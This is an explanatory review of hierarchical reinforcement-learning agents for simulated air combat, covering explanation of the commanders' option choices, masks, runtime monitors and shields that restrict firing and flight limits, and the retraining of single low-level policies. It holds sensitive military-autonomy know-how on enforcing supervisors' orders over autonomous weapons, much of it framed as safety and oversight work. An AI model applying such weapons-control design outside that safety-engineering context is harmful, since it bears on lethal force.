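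Pope and colleagues checked whether the low-level policies behaved as intended by having experts with experience as a pilot and an Air Force officer watch a few playbacks. The team then adjusted the rewards in response. This is a sensible way to catch a policy that plainly doesn't match its name, but a few playbacks can easily miss behaviour that appears only in unusual fights, such as the fleeing.

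The choices are also hard to interpret because each can be so short. Words such as "aggressive" describe a pattern that develops over several seconds, but PHANG-MAN's selector can switch policies after a tenth of a second. If it alternates between the two shooters, the resulting manoeuvre may match neither name. Pope and colleagues credit the selector with creating new strategies by combining complementary behaviours, but the record lists only the individual policies and has no name for the strategy they form.

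### Finding out why the commander chose an option

The selection record shows which option the commander chose, but not why. In the May paper, Selmonaj and colleagues, who designed the commander, examined how often four versions of it targeted the nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest opponent. The nearest was the most common target overall, but one version chose the most distant opponent more often than the others did. They call the variability in the commanders' results "challenging to elucidate", because it depends on the particular fight and on what the low-level policies do between choices. Two similar choices can therefore lead to different situations, and so to different later choices, even when the commander is unchanged.

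The October paper suggests looking for reasons in the distances and angles at which the commander picks attack, engage or defend, but leaves this for other work and points to the group's research for NATO. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in a NATO journal, reviews explanation methods for groups of learning agents and adapts several to simulated air combat. Selmonaj and colleagues want to connect the agents' tactics with reasoning that people can follow, and they regard the lack of explanations as an obstacle to military use. The uses they envisage include strategic planning and training military personnel, both of which leave time to study a finished fight.

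An analyst could write the conditions as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about distances and angles that ends in an option. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*, a newsletter article, reports that partners in an air-combat project presented a method for extracting decision trees from neural networks at AAAI 2026, an artificial-intelligence conference. Their networks find paths for several agents at once, a different problem from a dogfight.

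Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, warn that a decision tree that performs as well as the original network may be so large that it is no easier to understand. This should be less of a problem for a commander than for a single policy, because the commander's tree only has to choose among three options and doesn't set the controls.

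Even so, the agreement rate could overstate how well a tree matched the October commander. A tree that always output "attack" would agree with it 76 per cent of the time in 3-vs-3 fights, so 90 per cent agreement would be less impressive than it sounds. A tree that never output "defend", the rarest option, could agree up to 96 per cent of the time and still miss every case in which the commander chose it.

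### Comparing the choice with its alternatives

An explanation can also show what the agent stood to gain from each action. Saldiran and colleagues, at Cranfield University, do this by reward decomposition. They divide the reward into parts that people can recognise, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each part:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s and then following the agent's usual policy. Each term on the right covers one part of the reward. If the chosen action has a higher total than an alternative, comparing the two term by term shows which parts of the reward account for the difference.

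Saldiran and colleagues applied this method to a simulated fight between two aircraft. They wanted to understand why, in their earlier work, their agent did better in some regions of the fight than in others, even against itself and from a symmetrical start. They extended the method from single decisions to whole tactical regions and showed which part of the reward dominated in each. They report that this revealed strengths and weaknesses in the agent's tactics, which is useful for debugging. To make the explanations clearer, they moved from a three-dimensional simulation to a two-dimensional one and gave the agent a small set of discrete actions.

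Their agent has no commander, but the method would suit one well. The October commander makes discrete choices, and its reward has only two parts, for kills and for losses. Suppose the estimates for attack were 2.4 from kills and −1.5 from the possible loss of the jet, while those for defend were 0.3 and −0.4. The totals would be 0.9 for attack and −0.1 for defend. The penalty for losing a jet is 5 points, so if we ignore discounting, these invented figures imply a 30 per cent chance of losing the jet after choosing attack and 8 per cent after choosing defend. A supervisor could then see the risk of attacking and object to it if it seemed too high.

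The Cranfield agent is a deep Q-network, which picks the action with the highest total, so the parts add up to the quantity that determined its choice. The October commander uses one network to choose the option, without comparing such totals, and a separate critic estimates the value of the whole situation during training. To explain a choice in the same way, an engineer would have to train further networks to estimate the value of each option. These might rank the options differently from the network that chooses, so the explanation could be convincing without describing how the commander reached its decision.

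The 2025 paper *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* also compares an agent's actions with the alternatives, and it too uses a form of deep Q-learning. With a commander, a researcher could test the alternatives directly in simulation by restoring the moment of the choice, forcing one of the other two options, and simulating the rest of the fight many times. This is practical because the commander has only three options. For a single policy with continuous controls, the researcher would first have to decide which of infinitely many alternatives to try.

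A choice lasting 0.15 seconds will rarely decide a fight, so its effect is hard to measure. With 200 repeats for each option and a win rate near 90 per cent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two options by about 3 percentage points, and one brief choice would probably shift it by less. The researcher could get a clearer result by holding the forced option for several seconds, but that would test a longer commitment than the commander made.

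### Explaining a team

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for showing how several jets work together, which an explanation of one jet's choice cannot do. The method records which agent took which action and when, finds recurring patterns, and turns them into a short sequence of joint actions. When the agents followed these sequences instead of the original policy, they won 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the original, although the abstract puts the result more modestly at 93 per cent of the original performance. This is a demanding test, because a sequence that only sounded plausible would probably have failed it.

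MEASE takes sequences of discrete actions as its input. The hierarchy has an advantage here because its selection record already lists an aircraft, an option and a time, whereas continuous stick positions are not discrete actions. The method would still need to be tried on air combat, where an opponent can disrupt any fixed sequence. MEASE also keeps only actions that a minimum number of agents perform in the same interval. With a minimum of two, the explanation would leave out a defensive action taken by only one jet.

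Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study agents that act separately, as each jet does in the October system. Their method summarises the order of tasks and how the agents cooperate. It also answers questions about when an agent takes an action, why it did not take another, and what it does under given conditions. In air combat, a person could ask why the second jet did not attack at a particular moment. Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four domains and with two learning algorithms.

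Most of these methods do not require a commander. An analyst could also use software to label each stretch of a single policy's flight as pursuing, fleeing or turning. These labels would describe what the aircraft did, so they would have exposed the fleeing in the May system. An option label has the advantage of identifying the network in control before the movement begins. But if a jet flees under the fight policy, even a perfect account of why the commander chose to fight would not explain the fleeing. The analyst would also have to explain the low-level network, which is much the same problem as explaining a single policy, though for a narrower task.

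### Whether explanations help people

Some of this research includes tests with people. Wai and colleagues asked 31 participants about the explanations in their study and report that the answers support the view that the explanations were clear and useful. Boggess and colleagues found that participants given their summaries and answers did significantly better on questions about the agents, and also rated their understanding and satisfaction higher. Better performance on questions is stronger evidence than participants' opinions, because people can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the system.

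Saldiran and colleagues summarise earlier user studies of other agents. Showing people the separate parts of an agent's expected reward helped them understand its preferences, but the parts were harder to make out in moving video than in still images, which is a concern for anything as fast as a dogfight. In one of the studies, explanations improved participants' understanding, but none of the methods earned a high trust score.

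These studies tested purpose-built explanations, but the argument for a commander depends on whether simply seeing "attack" or "defend" beside an aircraft helps a person predict what it will do. An experiment could stop replays at random moments and ask participants where the aircraft will be in three seconds and whether it will have fired. One group would see only the aircraft, and another would also see the commander's current option. A third would see labels that software inferred from the aircraft's recent movement, which would also be available for a single policy without a commander. If the second group did no better than the third, the commander's labels would offer no advantage for prediction.

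Some replays should show an aircraft fleeing under the fight policy. A label that usually helps could make people confidently wrong in these cases, so participants should also say how sure they are of each prediction.

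## Restricting what the system may do

When a supervisor orders a simulated team not to fire, engineers can remove an option from the commander, remove an action from the low-level policies, or place a runtime monitor between the software and the aircraft. Each method guarantees something different. Removing an option is the easiest, but it does not guarantee that nobody fires.

So far, designers have mostly discouraged unwanted behaviour with training penalties, which make it less rewarding but do not rule it out. In their May 2025 system, Selmonaj and colleagues subtracted 2 points from an aircraft's reward when it shot down a friendly aircraft. Penalising the victim as well reduced friendly fire, but more fights ended in draws, so they kept the original reward and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That choice is reasonable in a simulation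 study, but a supervisor who wants friendly fire never to happen needs a rule outside the networks.

### Forbidding the attack option

An option mask acts on the commander's output. Suppose the October 2025 commander gives probabilities of 70 per cent to attack, 20 per cent to engage and 10 per cent to defend. The mask sets the probability of attack to zero and rescales the others, so engage gets 67 per cent and defend 33 per cent. In options terminology, the mask shrinks the initiation set of attack. It must also immediately terminate any attack already under way, which could otherwise continue for up to fifteen low-level steps.

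If nothing bypasses the mask, the attack network never controls the aircraft, and an engineer can check this by reading a short piece of code. But blocking that network does not guarantee that the aircraft follows the supervisor's order about its gun.

All three low-level policies in the October system have a shoot command. Selmonaj and colleagues write that agents "should only destroy opponents when in attack mode", but they describe nothing in the software that enforces this. The engage and defend policies are penalised 0.1 points per shot and 5 points for losing the aircraft, so they still benefit from a shot that lowers the chance of being shot down by more than 2 percentage points. One step of fire succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so the defend policy gains by firing whenever an opponent in the cannon's zone would otherwise have more than a 2.5 per cent chance of shooting down its aircraft.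 This calculation ignores discounting and any distance reward the policy gives up when the duel ends. Selmonaj and colleagues do not report how often the defend policy fires.

The May system does even less to discourage shooting during escape. Its escape policy has the same actions as the fight policy, including the cannon and, for one of the two aircraft types, rockets. The escape policy's reward has no penalty for shots and no bonus for kills. An aircraft that shoots down its pursuer is more likely to survive, so training can favour firing without rewarding it directly. Selmonaj and colleagues count kills when they evaluate the escape policy. When they tested the commander against opponents that only tried to escape, they noted that those opponents could still fire.

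Their first version, published in 2023, had the same feature. Selmonaj and colleagues acknowledge in that paper that escaping aircraft can destroy opponents, but consider the behaviour correct because the training results suggested that the aircraft earned their reward mainly by escaping. Those results are evidence only of what the policy usually does, so a supervisor who puts every aircraft into escape mode by forbidding the fight option still cannot rule out shots.

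### Disabling the trigger

An action mask changes the output of a low-level policy before it reaches the aircraft. In the October system, a mask that forbids firing would replace every shoot command with "do not shoot" and leave the flight controls unchanged. In the May system, it would have to cover the cannon and the rockets separately.

With this mask in place, no aircraft fires, whichever option the commander chooses. This holds regardless of what the networks have learned, how the opponent behaves or how accurate the flight model is, provided that the mask works and every weapon command passes through it. The mask cannot recall a rocket launched before the order, and in the May simulation a rocket destroys any aircraft it reaches.

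Engineers can disable a single policy's trigger output in the same way, so the hierarchy has no advantage for this order. But it makes a more selective rule easy to write. The software could pass on a shoot command only while the attack option is running, which would turn the designers' expectation about attack mode into a guarantee. A supervisor could then stop all firing by forbidding attack, and the selection record would reliably show when each aircraft was able to fire. But the engage and defend policies would no longer be able to shoot in self-defence, and the published experiments do not measure the effect of that restriction.

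Disabling the trigger does not change how the networks fly. An attack policy without a working cannon would keep closing in on its opponent, because doing so led to kills in training, and it might take risks that made sense only when it could shoot first. The fight policy in the May system receives the amount of ammunition left as an input. Engineers could set this to zero when they disable the trigger, in case the network learned to fly differently when out of ammunition. The October paper lists no such input.

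Agents usually perform better under a restriction if they were trained with it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), whose test problems include cruise control and an oil pump, reports that agents trained under a safety restriction outperformed agents that received it only afterwards. The latter may have learned a strategy that conflicts with the restriction, so that each intervention hurts performance more. Frozen policies can receive a new restriction only after training. As a compromise, engineers can leave the low-level policies frozen and retrain only the commanders with the restriction in force, which is the shorter part of the training. The commanders could then learn when attack is still worth choosing without a cannon, although the attack policy would fly as before.

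### What the menu lets a supervisor forbid

A supervisor may allow the team to fight but order it to leave one aircraft alone. The May commander can choose between a jet's two nearest opponents. The 2023 commander could choose among three, and one setting changes that number, according to *Heterogeneous Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering*, the notes that accompany the group's code. An option mask can therefore remove the protected aircraft from this list of targets. The list is ordered by distance, so the mask has to find the aircraft's current place in it before every decision.

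This guarantees that the commander never gives the protected aircraft to the fight policy as its target. The protected aircraft can still be shot down, because the cannon in the May simulation can hit anything inside a cone up to 4.5 kilometres long. Aircraft sometimes shot down friends, even though the commander can never choose a friend as a target.

The October system cannot choose its target, because each low-level policy observes only the nearest enemy. None of the commander's outputs refers to a particular opponent, so an option mask cannot rule out one target and leave the others. An engineer could forbid the attack policy whenever the protected aircraft is the nearest, but this would also stop the jet from attacking anyone else, and the other two policies could still fire. The engineer could instead give the low-level policy data about the second-nearest enemy, which would resemble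 what these policies observed in their training duels. However, the jet would then have no information about the aircraft closest to it, which could be the one about to shoot.

Neither commander chooses a weapon, an altitude or a minimum distance, so rules about these also have to be applied below the commander. Selmonaj and colleagues plan to give the commander more detailed commands, such as "defending the position" or the choice of weapon, and a supervisor could then forbid each of these too. In their October paper, however, they defend a small set of low-level policies as simple and robust.

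The May experiments give little sign that a longer menu is harder to learn to use. Commanders that observed three opponents generally won less often than commanders that observed two. The average drop was about 7 percentage points when they could also choose their target, and about 8 when they could choose only between fight and escape. The additional information, rather than the additional choice, seems to have caused the difficulty.

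### Monitors that take control

Some limits concern where the aircraft is. Removing one option or one action cannot enforce them, because no single stick movement causes an aircraft to fly into the ground. A runtime monitor instead checks the aircraft's state and takes control when necessary.

The Simplex architecture is an early design of this kind. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes how the computer scientist Lui Sha combined a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one in 2001. The system switches between them to gain the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), on cooperative monitoring of safety-critical autonomous systems, develops the idea further.

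*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider family of such methods. The primary controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, because the monitor's guarantee does not depend on how that controller works. Engineers therefore do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the primary controller.

Their main example is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It would have needed to do the same if a neural network had flown the aircraft into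 that dive.

A monitor has to intervene while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which the aircraft is within its limits now, from safe states, from which the controller can keep it within them. A safe set S lies inside the allowed states and satisfies

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

where x(t) is the state at time t. The May simulation shows why the difference matters. Its more agile aircraft flies at up to 900 knots and turns at no more than 5° per second, which gives a turning circle with a radius of 5.3 kilometres. The commander makes a new choice when an aircraft comes within 5 kilometres of the map's edge. A jet flying straight at the edge at full speed can no longer turn away in time at that point unless it also slows down. Its state is allowed, but it is not safe for a backup controller that can only turn.

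### From formula to flight test

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor called Guardrails on a real aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state, in this case a level turn of up to 180°, and measures how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit:

m = min{ smallest margin during the manoeuvre, margin at its end }

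The first margin is the distance from the limits, and the second shows whether the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can hold safely. If m is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre still works. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·backup, with λ = exp(−β·max{0, m})

The constant β sets how early the intervention begins. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

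During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and pilot in multiples of gravity. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. In the altitude test, it held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot kept partial control. But the load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had modelled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated.

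Those small violations show that the guarantee covers only the simplified aircraft for which Singletary and colleagues prove it, a point mass flying without wind at zero angle of attack. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. Engineers can add a margin for such differences, but they have to estimate its size.

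No learned policy flew in these tests, although the VISTA can fly under AI control. A pilot deliberately attacking the limits is a good test of a monitor, but the proof also assumes that small changes in the aircraft's state do not make the primary controller's commands jump. A commander can break this assumption when it hands control from one low-level policy to another. The proof does permit jumps at particular moments in time, and engineers might be able to treat handoffs as jumps of this kind, but they would have to check.

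### Shields and the choice of option

A related method suits agents that choose from a short list of actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a "shield" from a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game against the environment, and the shield permits an action only if the agent can still obey the rule afterwards, whatever the environment does within the model.

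One of their examples is a water tank that must never overflow. It holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. An alarm at 100 litres would come too late, because opening the valve could add up to 6 litres before the controller can close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the second method works with a fixed policy, so it would work with frozen low-level policies. They prove that the shield's rule holds as long as the environment behaves in ways its model allows.

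A shield on the commander becomes useful only once engineers have proved that the low-level policies differ in some relevant way, for instance that one of them cannot fire. To decide whether attack is safe for the next 0.15 seconds, the shield needs a model of what the attack network might do in that time. If engineers cannot prove anything about the network, the model has to allow for every possible movement of the controls. All three of the commander's options then have the same possible consequences, and the shield must permit all of them or none. With such a proof, the commander seems a natural place for a shield, because it has only three options and its probabilities already rank them. The shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues can use such a ranking to take the first safe action.

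For limits on altitude or position, placing the monitor below both levels, where it checks the controls, is therefore simpler. It works equally well there with a single policy instead of a hierarchy. The hierarchy still helps engineers study the interventions, because they can count how often the monitor took over under each option and see which low-level policy tends to approach the limits. The log must record the monitor's interventions separately, or it will show "attack" while the backup controller is flying the aircraft.

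A simple manoeuvre that engineers can analyse, like the roll and pull-up in the F-16's system, would be a better backup than the defend policy. Defend is another neural network, not a high-assurance controller, and it was trained to get away from an enemy rather than to stay above a minimum altitude. Even a simple manoeuvre helps only if the monitor triggers it while the aircraft can still recover.

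A monitor can enforce the order not to fire more easily than an altitude limit, since it only has to block the trigger and does not have to leave time for the aircraft to recover. If it runs on separate hardware next to the weapon, the guarantee no longer depends on the software that contains the policies and masks. The monitor can also apply the order selectively, for example by blocking the cannon whenever a friend is in the firing zone. This would rule out the friendly cannon kills that the penalty in the May system only made less common. The simulation supplies every aircraft's exact position and team, but on a real aircraft the guarantee would depend on sensors and correct identification, and it would not cover a friend who flew into the path of rounds already in the air.

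### Rules that fit into a formula

Monitors work best with limits that are inequalities on quantities the aircraft can measure. Singletary and colleagues use the first four limits in this table, and Hobbs and colleagues give the last as an example for two aircraft in formation.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | H − H_min ≥ 0 |
| Maximum altitude | H_max − H ≥ 0 |
| Straight boundary on the map | n · (p − p₀) ≥ 0 |
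| Load factor | N − N_min ≥ 0 and N_max − N ≥ 0 |
| 30 metres between aircraft | distance − 30 ≥ 0 |

Here H is the altitude, N the load factor and p the aircraft's position. The boundary passes through the point p₀, and the vector n is perpendicular to it and points towards the permitted side. To enforce several limits at once, the monitor keeps the smallest of the left-hand sides at zero or above. The limits can still conflict, for example when the only turn that avoids a boundary needs more g than the pilot's limit allows. The monitor therefore needs a backup manoeuvre that satisfies all the limits at once.

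Other rules are easy to write in a simulation but hard to apply outside it. "Fire only if the opponent has fired first" only requires the system to remember whether the opponent has fired, and the fight policy in the May system already receives a signal that shows whether its opponent is shooting. A real aircraft would have to detect the shots and determine who fired them. If it mistook something else for an attack, a shield could apply the rule correctly and still permit the wrong shot.

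Proportionate force is harder still, because someone must weigh the harm an attack may do to civilians against its military value. The inputs in these simulations are mostly positions, speeds, angles and distances. They do not include who is on the ground or why the attack matters, and adding that information would not settle how much harm is too much. Engineers could use a simpler rule, such as no firing within 5 kilometres of a town, and prove that a monitor enforces it, but a person would still have to judge whether 5 kilometres is enough for a given attack.

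## Correcting behaviour by replacing one policy

A mask or a monitor can block an unwanted action, but the unchanged network will produce it again. To correct the behaviour, engineers have to change a network. The commander architecture lets them change one low-level policy and keep the others.

The fight policy in the May 2025 system sometimes fled when its side far outnumbered the other. Engineers can see from the selection record that this policy had control at those moments, so they know which network to retrain. The designers suspected that it had too little training in lopsided fights, so engineers could retrain it with more of them and replace the old version. The escape policy's weights would not change, so tests of that policy on its own would still hold.

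### Retraining a single policy

In a single policy, fighting and escaping share the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one can disturb the other. This can happen because training a network on one small batch of experience also changes its outputs in states outside that batch, an effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls churn. If these changes add up until the network loses an earlier skill, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

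How much a network forgets depends heavily on its size and on how engineers retrain it. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a robot-control model with seven billion parameters one simulated task after another. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small addition to them. The model's success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points, and it finished one set of tasks with an average success rate of 81 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when they updated all the weights. The success rate of a network with 12 million parameters fell from about 67 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers also measured how strongly training on a new task interfered with what the network already knew, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

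The air-combat networks are more like the small one. Those in the October 2025 system have layers of only 200 neurons, and neither the Swiss group nor Lockheed Martin started from a large pretrained model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar difference when robots learned by imitating demonstrations. Even with a fifth of the old data mixed into later training, small networks trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 percentage points on earlier tasks, while two large pretrained models lost at most 3.

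Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training on examples, as *RL's Razor* (2025) reports for language models and simulated robots. It does not prevent it, though. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found catastrophic forgetting in models that learned a series of recent and varied visual reasoning tasks. Common training methods limit how far a policy drifts on the new task's data, whereas forgetting depends on its drift on the old task. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

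|J − J′| ≤ B·√(H·D/2)

Here J and J′ are the expected rewards on the old task before and after retraining, B is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the number of steps. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per step, which measures how much retraining changed the action probabilities in situations the old policy encountered on the old task.

The proof concerns models that generate text, but the same argument works for a simulated fight if the opponent follows the same rules before and after retraining. A five-minute fight at fifty actions per second has 15,000 steps. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, D must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the formula to guarantee that the win rate falls by no more than 5 percentage points. D is zero for a frozen policy, but useful retraining would probably raise it above this threshold. The win rate may fall far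 less than the formula allows, but engineers would have to rerun the old tests to find out.

These researchers usually assume that the old tasks are no longer available, but air-combat engineers have the simulator and can keep training a policy on old fights while it learns new ones. In the imitation study, mixing in old data eliminated one large model's 70-percentage-point drop on earlier tasks. A single policy could therefore probably learn to stop fleeing without forgetting much else.

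However, its engineers would have to retest everything, because any of its weights may have changed. They would also have to check more than the win rate. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can remove a language model's safety guardrails. Similarly, a retrained pilot could shoot better and win more often, but be worse at staying above the minimum altitude.

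The one low-level policy that engineers retrain can also forget what it learned earlier. For example, a fight policy that learns to press its attack in lopsided fights may get worse in even ones. Freezing the other policies confines the forgetting to the retrained network but doesn't prevent it.

Separate networks also cannot learn from one another. Hu and colleagues tested a method that gives each new task its own weights. It forgot nothing, but learning one task did not help with the next, and its final success rate was about one percentage point below that of ordinary sequential training. The difference was small in their experiments, but in air combat, using separate networks could mean fixing the same fault several times. If all the October policies recovered badly from low altitude, engineers would have to correct six networks.

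### Why the commander usually needs retraining too

A commander learns what tends to happen after each of its choices, which depends on the low-level policies it trained with. Freezing kept those policies from changing while the commander learned, avoiding a difficulty that *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) describes in systems that train both levels together. Replacing a policy afterwards causes the same difficulty all at once. The commander still makes the same choice in any given situation, but that choice may no longer be a good one.

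Suppose three jets face a single opponent, and the commander orders all of them to fight. Under the old fight policy, one or two might have fled. Under the corrected policy, all three close in on the same target with cannons that can hit friendly aircraft. Every jet now fights as ordered, but the team may shoot down more of its own aircraft. Neither the commander's training nor a duel would have revealed this.

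Replacing one policy can also affect policies that nobody has touched, because it changes the situations in which they take over. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, analyse this for an agent that crosses a series of rooms while avoiding moving obstacles. They train separate policies for each room, and a planner chooses which one to use. The states in which the agent enters a room depend on the planner and on the policies used in other rooms. In the worst case, the errors measured for each room are unrelated to the error of the whole system. Delgrange and colleagues prove that results for separate rooms can carry over to the whole system under conditions on the states covered in training and how accurately the engineers have modelled the entrances.

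Their planner is easier to update than a commander. It is the solution to a small mathematical model, not a neural network, and the model contains an estimated value for each way of entering and leaving a room. After replacing a policy, an engineer could re-estimate the affected values and solve the model again. This method does not transfer directly to air combat, because a dogfight has no rooms or doors, so the air-combat designers have to train their commanders by trial and error.

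Training took up to a month for each of PHANG-MAN's low-level policies and a week for its selector, on cloud machines with 64 processors and eight graphics cards. At that rate, replacing one of the three policies and retraining the selector could take about five weeks. Retraining all three would use almost three times as much computing, but a team with enough machines could train them in parallel and finish in the same five weeks, so the modular design saves time only if machines are scarce.

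The October system takes less training time to correct. Based on the training times that Selmonaj and colleagues give, a new low-level policy needs up to 100 hours for its four levels. Both commanders probably need retraining even if only an F-16 policy changes, because F-16s and A-4s fly in the same team and each commander observes the nearest friend. Retraining them takes up to 60 more hours, for a total of up to 160, compared with up to 660 for the whole system.

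Engineers might shorten the commander's retraining by reusing old experience. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced HIRO, corrects experience gathered with earlier low-level policies so that the upper level can still learn from it. PHANG-MAN's selector also learned from stored experience. Engineers could keep the records of what happened while an unchanged policy had control, which would remain accurate, and discard the rest. The October commanders could not reuse old experience this way because they learn only from new fights.

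A careful team would first test the new policy under the old commander. If the results were acceptable, the team could skip retraining and keep a commander whose behaviour it already knew. A retrained commander is a new function that may choose differently even in situations unrelated to the fault, so earlier observations of when and how often the commander attacks no longer apply.

### A published swap

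No published air-combat experiment replaces a low-level policy and leaves the commander unchanged. The closest evidence comes from the thirteen versions of PHANG-MAN that Pope and colleagues compare. Agents 3 and 4 share a low-level policy for seeking a protected position behind the opponent, but agent 3 combines it with the aggressive shooter and agent 4 with the conservative one. Pope and colleagues trained a separate selector for each pair. Each agent then fought three opponents 100 times.

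| Opponent | Agent 3: win / draw / loss | Agent 4: win / draw / loss | Change in wins minus losses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 44 / 35 / 21 | 57 / 28 / 15 | +19 | 10.7 |
| Conservative shooter | 42 / 29 / 29 | 53 / 7 / 40 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Aggressive shooter | 50 / 27 / 23 | 49 / 14 / 37 | −15 | 12.3 |
| All three | 136 / 91 / 73 | 159 / 49 / 92 | +4 | 20.6 |

Total wins minus losses rose only from 63 to 67. The swap appears to have helped a good deal against agent 1 but hurt against the aggressive shooter, and an engineer who looked only at the total would miss both changes.

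With 100 fights per opponent, chance could explain them. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the variance of a single fight is w + l − (w − l)², where w and l are the proportions of wins and losses. Against agent 1, this gives 0.597 for agent 3 and 0.544 for agent 4. The standard error of the difference over 100 fights each is then

√(100 × (0.597 + 0.544)) ≈ 10.7

The gain of 19 is 1.8 standard errors and the fall of 15 is 1.2. Researchers usually want at least two before they treat a difference as real, so these figures are evidence of a side effect but not proof. Each agent would need about 270 fights against that opponent for a shift of 15 per 100 fights to reach two standard errors.

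The calculation treats the fights as independent, but Pope and colleagues flew each of 50 starting situations from both sides, so the true error may be a little different. The calculation also leaves out chance differences between the two selectors' training. Two later versions, 9a and 9b, have the same types of policy and the same selector reward, and seem to differ only by a day of training, but their totals are 116 and 134.

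The draws show a clearer difference, falling from 91 to 49 out of 300, a change of more than four standard errors. Agent 4 won 23 more fights than agent 3 and lost 19 more, so the two agents almost certainly fight differently even though their totals are nearly equal. A supervisor who cared more about losing aircraft than about winning might well reject the swap. The shooters' names would have been a poor guide here, because agent 4 had the conservative shooter but drew fewer fights.

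Two other comparisons change only one low-level policy. Agent 2 replaces agent 1's position-seeking policy with a newer version that acts fifty times a second instead of ten and has an extra penalty for getting too close. Its total is 56, compared with 52 for agent 1. In agent 5, that newer policy has two weeks of training instead of one, and the total rises to 77. An engineer would hope for this kind of improvement from retraining a weak policy, but the gain of 21 is only about one standard error. The other versions mostly differ in several ways at once, such as the selector's reward, the starting positions and the number of policies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a single replacement.

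### Adding a policy

Sometimes the agent lacks a skill, and the failure can't clearly be traced to any existing policy. Pope and colleagues describe an opponent that often forced their agent below the minimum altitude. They took this as a sign that they needed to add a policy with better low-altitude tactics. Adding one doesn't change the existing policies.

In principle, adding a policy can't lower the best performance a commander could achieve, since the commander could ignore it. A learned commander may not reach that performance, because it has to learn when the new policy helps and may choose it at the wrong moments. It also needs an additional output for the new policy, so engineers can't keep the old commander unchanged, as they might after replacing a policy.

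PHANG-MAN had two low-level policies in agent 6 and three in agent 7, and the total rose from 95 to 111. Pope and colleagues also changed the selector's reward between the two agents, and the gain could be due to chance, so the comparison gives little evidence about the value of a third policy.

Adding a policy can also open a gap in the rules that restrict the system. A mask that blocks only option 2, attack, would allow a new option 3 that also shoots. Engineers can avoid this by listing the options the commander may use, so that a new one stays blocked until someone approves it.

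*Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single robot policy. It adds new groups of parameters, called experts, and freezes others to protect earlier behaviour. It also retrains on a selection of less than 10 per cent of the old demonstrations. Engineers can therefore get some of the benefit of separate modules without a commander, but they would have no named options to log or forbid.

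### Adaptability and stability

Hu and colleagues describe a general trade-off in machine learning called the stability–plasticity dilemma. The more firmly a system keeps what it has learned, the harder it usually is for it to learn something new. Freezing the low-level policies strongly favours stability, and Selmonaj and colleagues concede that it may make the October system somewhat less adaptable.

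Retraining the commander helps only if the existing policies already have the skills it needs. For example, a new commander could switch between the October policies better, but it could not make them launch a missile, because they have no launch command, since the simulation left missiles out. It also could not make them track a second enemy, because each policy observes only the nearest one.

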